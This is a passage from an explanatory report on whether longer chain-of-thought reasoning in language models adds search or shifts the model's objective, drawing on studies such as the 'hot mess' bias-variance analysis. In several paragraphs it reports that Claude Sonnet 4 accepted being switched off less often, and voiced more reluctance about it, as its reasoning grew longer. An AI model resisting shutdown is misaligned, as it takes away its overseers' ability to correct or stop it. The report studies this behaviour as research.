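Counting with distractors is harder to classify. The models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. This could reflect a faulty objective, if the model treats using every number as the mark of a good answer, or a loss of focus. A faulty objective would probably produce the same kind of wrong answer repeatedly, while a loss of focus would produce more varied ones, but an accuracy curve can't show the difference.

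Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of AI safety questions to test models' stated attitudes. On one set, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. The share rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3 and hardly changed for R1. The researchers highlighted this set because its trends were clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. A model's answers about being switched off may also differ from its behaviour.

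### Whether the length caused the errors

In the natural set-up, longer reasoning may accompany errors without causing them. A reader pointed out in a comment on *inverse scaling in test time compute 2*, a forum post that summarises the paper, that a confused model may both reason for longer and answer wrongly. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar explanation from earlier work, that short answers may come from chains that started on the right path, and long ones from chains that started badly and struggled to recover. Forcing the long chains to stop early would not make their answers right.

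This could explain R1's fall from 70 to 30 per cent, since R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the reasoning length. It cannot explain the controlled results for Opus 4, which compare average accuracy at budgets the researchers chose. But the prompt's wording changed with the budget, and a phrase such as "think harder" may itself lead the model to treat a simple question as a trick. The controlled set-up therefore does not fully meet the budget test's requirement that the prompt stay fixed.

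Comparing different points in the same chain of reasoning avoids some of these problems. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupted models after every step and made them answer immediately. They called it harmful overthinking when a model gave the right answer at some point but a wrong one at the end. With several models that reason about images, this happened on 24 per cent of questions with free-form answers and 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions. VL-Rethinker, for example, scored 73.0 per cent on one mathematics benchmark, but would have scored 84.9 per cent if it had always stopped at its first right answer.

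The higher figure comes from an oracle, and a chain with 20 or 30 stopping points has many chances to reach the right answer by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple choice, where harmful overthinking was less common. But the questions differed between the two formats, so the comparison isn't decisive. Ordinary early-stopping methods shortened the reasoning but did not reduce harmful overthinking, perhaps because they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

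Later studies found more evidence that distractors matter. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant or misleading text to questions from eleven datasets. Misleading text written for each question cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. When the questions contained distractors, accuracy also declined as models used more reasoning tokens, although confusion could again explain both the length and the errors. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) made a controlled comparison by switching models' reasoning on and off. Reasoning consistently made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring stray instructions inside a reference text. The paper reports a different trend for larger models.

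More reasoning effort still occasionally lowers newer models' accuracy. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests whether models can work out what words such as "this" refer to. GPT-5.2's score, which weights each type of case equally, rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at extra-high effort. But accuracy fell when effort increased from high to maximum for Claude Opus 4.6, from low to high for Gemini 3 Pro, and from medium to high for Gemini 3 Flash. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on the tasks that Gema and colleagues built, so those models' steady gains on Argo-Bench don't show that they would resist the same distractors.

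### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether a model makes the same mistake each time or different ones. They ran each question at least 30 times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if its answers are right on average but vary from run to run.

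For example, suppose a model gets a question with four options right 40 per cent of the time. Each answer can be represented as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and its error is the squared distance from the correct answer's list. If all the wrong answers go to one option, bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 and variance is 0.48, so the error-incoherence is 0.48/1.20, or 0.40. If the wrong answers divide equally among three options, bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48, variance is 0.72, and the error-incoherence is 0.60. Accuracy is 40 per cent in both cases, but a vote over many samples would return the wrong answer in the first and the right one in the second. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a measure based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and report similar results with squared error.

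Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer. Much of this could be because models reason longer on harder questions, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. On GPQA and software repairs, the longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although average accuracy was about the same in both halves.

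That result fits neither simple reading of the budget test. If longer reasoning were a more thorough search with a fixed score, separate attempts should eventually agree on the highest-scoring answer, which would be right in a search failure and wrong in an objective failure. The scatter should therefore shrink in both cases, but here it grew. Someone who plotted only accuracy against length would see a flat line and might blame the objective, even though voting can often correct scattered errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to group size and the bias did not change.

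But the scatter grew only with lengths that the models had chosen themselves. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This result is closer to what the simple reading predicts. Althoubi found that switching reasoning on makes wrong answers more alike, which also suggests that reasoning does not scatter errors in general. The growing variance is therefore a reason not to treat natural length as a search budget, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when an experimenter increases the budget.

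### Criticism of the bias-variance reading

Even the comparison within a question may have nothing to do with how the model reasons. The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the options, while a long one can support more. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions themselves.

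Another critic, RobertM, objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence, as a share of error, reveals little about how a system will behave. A model that is almost never wrong can have high error-incoherence if its few errors are random, and a broken model that always gives the same output has none. In the long-shot question, for example, if the wrong outputs are all the same answer, error-incoherence under squared error equals the success rate, so it rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as more samples fix the failure. A rise in error-incoherence is therefore informative only when the error rate is also known, as in the comparison of long and short attempts, where accuracy barely changed.

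RobertM also argues that the paper and its publicity draw unjustified conclusions about future AI. Hägele and colleagues had suggested that the failures of advanced systems would look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A reply on the researchers' behalf agreed that some of the writing, especially in the accompanying blog post, overstated the implications, and that "incoherence" was a confusing name for a measure of whether errors are consistent across attempts. The revised paper calls the measure error-incoherence.

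The choice of tasks limits the conclusion as well. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the difference between that objective and the one its developers intended. The second part is close to what this report calls an objective failure, and they believe their tasks contained no meaningful amount of it. They expect it to dominate the errors of very capable models whose training objectives are badly specified. Their results can't show how reasoning length would affect such errors.

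*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that varied errors can also have several causes. An agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or weigh its values wrongly. The post proposes repeating the important information just before the agent decides and, separately, giving the agent a way to ask for more. If the reminder fixes a failure, the agent had lost track of information, whereas if being able to ask fixes it, the agent was missing information. Failures that persist under both changes would be the best candidates for a faulty objective. The author expects few to persist but has not run the experiment.

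## Whether longer reasoning is more search for the same objective

The budget test assumes that extra compute extends the search without changing the objective. Best-of-N sampling can guarantee this because drawing another sample doesn't change the program that scores the samples. In a single chain of thought, one network generates answers, evaluates them and determines when to stop, so nobody can change one part while holding the others fixed.

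### Reflection after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what reasoning models do once they have an answer. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used a language model to mark every point where a chain arrived at a candidate answer. They defined "reflection" as everything after the first candidate answer. More than 90 per cent of reflections ended in the same answer as before, and usually fewer than 2 per cent replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

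A flat budget curve from longer reasoning therefore doesn't rule out a search failure. Suppose a model reaches a wrong answer after 2,000 tokens and spends another 6,000 confirming it. Its accuracy is the same at 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, as it would be if the model had compared many answers and preferred the wrong one. But if it never considered another answer, the failure could still be a search failure. Under best-of-N, by contrast, each extra sample is at least a new attempt.

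Corrections are rare partly because many first answers are already right. *REIN* (2026) reports on a system that drafts an answer, reflects and then delivers a final one. Reflection repaired 82 of the 747 wrong drafts (11.0 per cent) and spoiled 22 of the 2,454 right ones (0.9 per cent). The repaired drafts make up only 2.6 per cent of all drafts.

Kang and colleagues' definition also leaves out any search before the first candidate. On harder problems, the models produced their first candidate later and reflected less, so the extra tokens may well go into finding an answer. Later attempts within a chain seem less careful. *FoE* (2026) reports that Qwen-8B-thinking reflected 62.5 per cent less often in its last solution to a problem than in its first.

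### When the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to MATH-500 problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump came after 13 to 23 per cent of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b.

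Before the jump, the models often held another answer with high confidence and then dropped it, which looks like search. Chains with such intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as those without. After the jump, the models kept writing doubts and checks, but their answers hardly changed. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers before the jump, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they altered a fifth of those after it. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because in the first case they also removed the later text, where the model might have caught the errors, and in the second they left the reasoning before the jump intact.

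How much of a chain of thought contributes to the answer also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes were accurate from the start of the reasoning. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, they improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Stopping once a probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Backtracking occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so a "wait" in the text can reflect a real change in the answer the model is heading towards.

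However, a successful probe doesn't show that the model's answer is already fixed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares probes with the answers models give when forced to stop reasoning, on calculations that involve carrying digits. The forced answers changed substantially during the reasoning and usually settled on the correct result only near the end.

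Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in a correct chain and made the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time on GSM8K's school mathematics and 40.9 per cent of the time on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of corruption differed between the two benchmarks, but the gap was even larger when they changed only numbers or operations, with 3.9 per cent wrong on GSM8K and 64.5 per cent on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. The written steps therefore influenced the answer more on tasks the model found harder, so longer reasoning is more likely to be added search on those tasks.

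There is also a theoretical case for treating reflection as search. According to *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), reflection helps if the model can locate an early mistake and resume from that point. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to find the earliest wrong step in short calculations with one planted error, it named the right step in a fair share of cases and a much later one in only a few.

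### Chosen and forced length

In budget forcing, an experimenter controls how long a model reasons by adding "Wait" where the model would have stopped or by ending its reasoning early. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the model s1-32B became more accurate as this method lengthened its reasoning.

Other models gained less. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that forcing a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to keep reasoning barely changed its accuracy, while a 70-billion-parameter one could get worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that repeatedly telling models to wait and think raised their accuracy at first and then lowered it. It attributes much of the early rise to more varied answers rather than better reasoning, and finds that splitting the same budget across several separate chains and taking a majority vote gave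 consistent gains.

Adding the word "Wait" to make a model continue after it has finished not only adds tokens but also suggests that something is wrong. That hint may prompt a useful check or make the model abandon a correct answer. Cutting a chain short at 2,000 tokens may leave the model with nothing to report if it was working towards an answer at 8,000.

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) analysed more than a million reasoning chains and found that spontaneous changes of approach were rare and seldom improved accuracy. But accuracy reliably improved when they triggered a change at moments of high uncertainty. The effect of a model's spontaneous changes is therefore a poor guide to how much the model could gain from reconsidering.

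Effort settings and token limits let the model adapt to its budget, but they control length only loosely. Gema and colleagues found a modest correlation between the budget they requested and the tokens their models used. An experimenter should therefore compare answers by the budget assigned rather than the tokens used, because how many tokens a model chooses to use depends partly on the difficulty of the question.

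### Why long answers are more often wrong

In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) tested 19 open models on five benchmarks. They took one answer per question and let each model stop on its own. For 97 per cent of the models, wrong answers used more compute on average than right ones. The researchers describe models looping or following flawed paths until they reach the length limit, which may well happen. But hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, so the same pattern would appear even if longer reasoning always helped.

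In an invented example, a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions, using either 1,000 or 5,000 tokens for each. Longer reasoning improves its accuracy on both kinds, but the model chooses short reasoning for 80 of the easy questions and only 20 of the hard ones.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy questions | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy on hard questions | 20% | 40% |
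| Accuracy when the model chooses the length | 76% | 51% |
| Accuracy when the experimenter sets one length for all | 55% | 67.5% |

When the model chooses how long to reason, long answers are 25 points less accurate than short ones, and wrong answers average about 3,700 tokens, compared with 2,600 for right ones. But long reasoning is 12.5 points more accurate than short reasoning when the experimenter sets the length.

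Comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't fully solve the problem, because some attempts start better than others. Suppose half the attempts at a question begin with a good plan, finish in 1,000 tokens and are right 90 per cent of the time. The other half begin with a bad plan, run to 5,000 tokens and are right 40 per cent of the time. If stopped at 1,000 tokens, they would be right only 10 per cent of the time. The long attempts are right less often than the short ones, but stopping every attempt at 1,000 tokens would lower overall accuracy from 65 to 50 per cent.

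Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to remove this difference by matching attempts on their plan. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired short answers with ones at least 50% longer that a language model judged to follow the same plan. In the unmatched data, length and accuracy correlated at −0.252 for Qwen3-4B. In the matched pairs, the relation almost disappeared. On MATH-500, the longer answers from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

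The content of the extra tokens mattered more than their number. Restating or elaborating a point was about as common when the longer answer won as when it lost, but for some groups of models, checking a result was more common when it won. Matching pairs by plan also removes part of what a budget test is meant to detect. A model that gives up one plan and tries another is searching, and comparing only answers that share a plan can't show whether that helps.

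Reasoning length matters more on some questions than others, and a benchmark average hides this. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares answers of different lengths to the same question. It finds that length has little relation to accuracy on questions a model almost always or almost never solves. On questions the model sometimes solves, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer. The models chose these lengths themselves, so the length with the highest accuracy may not be the best limit to impose.

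### When the standard may change

Even if a model does search as it reasons, its objective may change along the way. Longer reasoning can introduce new considerations, change how the model interprets the question, or lead it away from an instruction. If longer reasoning produces a different answer, that answer may be better by the original objective, or it may result from a new objective.

Claude Sonnet 4's answers to Gema and colleagues' questions about being switched off may be an example. Without reasoning, the model tended to dismiss the idea that it could want to survive. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, it acknowledged some preference for continuing but discussed it in practical terms, such as whether a system was still useful. With up to 16,384 tokens, it wrote more about reluctance and concern but often doubted that these were real. It seems to have weighed different considerations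 at different lengths, but the ones it wrote down may not have determined its choice, as Jia and Mu's experiments with corrupted steps illustrate.

Changes in how well a model follows instructions are also hard to interpret. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) finds that switching on reasoning made models better at following instructions that required planning but worse at following those that required precision. Longer final answers, which leave more room for small slips, explained only part of the loss. The rest could have occurred because the models gave the precision instructions less weight, or because they gave them the same weight but made more mistakes.

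Claude Opus 4's shift from hours of study to sleep and stress when predicting students' grades can also be explained in two ways. The model's standard for judging a prediction may have changed, or it may have been trying to predict grades accurately throughout, but reasoning gave it worse beliefs about what affects them. The predictions alone are consistent with both explanations.

### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

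Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. A policy π specifies what the agent does in every situation, and a planner p is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π.

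For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. At least three odd pairs therefore fit every agent:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner simply produces π.
- The agent is perfectly rational, because the reward is 1 for whatever it does and 0 for everything else.
- The agent is perfectly irrational. Its reward is −1 for whatever it does and 0 for everything else, and it always picks the worst action.

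If any pair (p, R) fits, so does the pair with both signs reversed, in which the agent wants the opposite of R and plans in exactly the wrong way to get it.

Preferring simple explanations does not reliably rule out such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A short program can turn any fitting pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and another can turn the policy into one of the three odd pairs. The odd pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds almost nothing to its length. These results require a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the odd ones, because it has to specify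 the strength of every bias.

A budget curve only adds observations of behaviour, which don't help because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. If the search budget counts as part of the situation, a planner that ignores its reward can reproduce the system's answers at every budget.

Varying the token budget helps tell search failures from objective failures only when combined with assumptions about the planner and the reward. For example, if a model answers A after 1,000 tokens and B after 8,000, at least four explanations fit.

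| Account | Answer the model scores higher | Effect of the extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired search failure | B at both lengths | The model found B |
| Lost focus | A at both lengths | The model lost track of A |
| Changed standard | A at 1,000 tokens, B at 8,000 | The score changed |
| No objective | Neither | The output changed |

Assuming that the score is fixed rules out a changed standard. Assuming that extra reasoning changes the answer only when the new one scores higher rules out lost focus and the absence of any objective. It also rules out the reversed version of the first account, in which the model scores A higher but gets better at avoiding it. Under both assumptions, the experimenter can conclude that the model scores B above A, but cannot tell how it scores an answer C that it never returned.

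The code guarantees both assumptions under best-of-N, but for a chain of thought they need separate evidence. The declines under forced reasoning are a reason to doubt at least one of them.

### Inferring the budget and the goal together

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) shows how stronger assumptions can help tell search failures from objective failures. In its opening illustration, an agent in a maze chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to reach, but settles for the blue star when finding the orange one takes a harder search. The natural conclusion is that the agent prefers orange but can't always find it. An agent that wanted orange stars only in easy places would act the same way, but the paper's method rules out this explanation by assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the difficulty of the search.

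The method treats the agent's budget β as unknown and averages over its possible values:

P(action | situation) = sum over β of P(β) × P(action | situation, R, β)

It then looks for the reward R and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most probable. This is practical when the agent uses an anytime algorithm, one that can stop at any step and still give an answer, because a single long run also gives the result for every shorter budget.

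Jacob and colleagues simulated five agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. The method recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44 per cent of their actions in new situations, compared with 20 per cent for a standard model that treats mistakes as random noise. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the method's estimates of the rewards. The method was therefore better at finding the budget than the goal, even though the simulated agents obeyed all its assumptions.

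For human chess, they trained a network on about six million moves to evaluate positions, then held it fixed while they estimated search budgets from a smaller set of games, rather than inferring the two together. The estimated budgets were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move. This supports the method as a measure of how much people search, but they assumed that the players' goal was to win.

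Plausible budgets don't prove that the model behind them is right. In another experiment, one person described a colour so that a partner could pick it out from three. The method inferred that speakers reasoned about their listener only in the hardest rounds, which is plausible. But it identified the intended colour 82.7 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 83.3 per cent for a model without that reasoning.

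Jacob and colleagues rely mainly on three assumptions: the agent runs a known algorithm and differs from others only in when it stops, the reward is the same at every budget, and the researchers know or have already learned how the agent evaluates unfinished plans. Someone testing a reasoning model can set the budget, whereas Jacob and colleagues had to infer it. But the tester doesn't know the algorithm, and a token limit doesn't determine search depth if the model spends half its tokens confirming an answer. The tester also can't assume that the reward stays the same, because that is part of what they are trying to find out.

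### Whether there is a separate objective to find

For some failures, the question may have no definite answer. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is by default a dynamical system, which moves from one state to the next, and that it acts as an optimizer only if training makes it one. They add that systems that optimize a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all dynamical systems. This is weak evidence about real models, because training doesn't pick systems at random and approximate optimization would be enough for a budget test. But if a model's preferences exist only as tendencies that shift with each new sentence, a longer search has no single score to maximize.

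Looking inside the network may not settle the matter either. Jia and Mu trained probes that predicted fairly well whether Gemma would ignore a corrupted step, correct it or follow it. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes identified mostly failed to change what the model did. The most successful version changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error. So even if a probe could read something like a score, that would not prove the model used the score to choose its answers.

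The distinction between search failures and objective failures can still be useful without a separate score inside the model. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of several sizes to imitate a procedure that minimises a simple mathematical function. As the networks grew, their systematic errors shrank faster than their random ones. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. They could draw this distinction from the outputs alone because they had chosen the function and knew where its minimum was.

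People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation could supply these assumptions. An engineer can adopt a practical assumption of this kind, treating a failure as a search failure if more attempts under the same standard fix it, and as an objective failure if fixing it takes a better standard. By that rule, the poor grade predictions were mainly an objective failure, since a few examples of real grades largely corrected them. The rule doesn't help with Claude Sonnet 4's answers about being switched off, because nobody has a way to check which reasoning length reveals what the model prefers.
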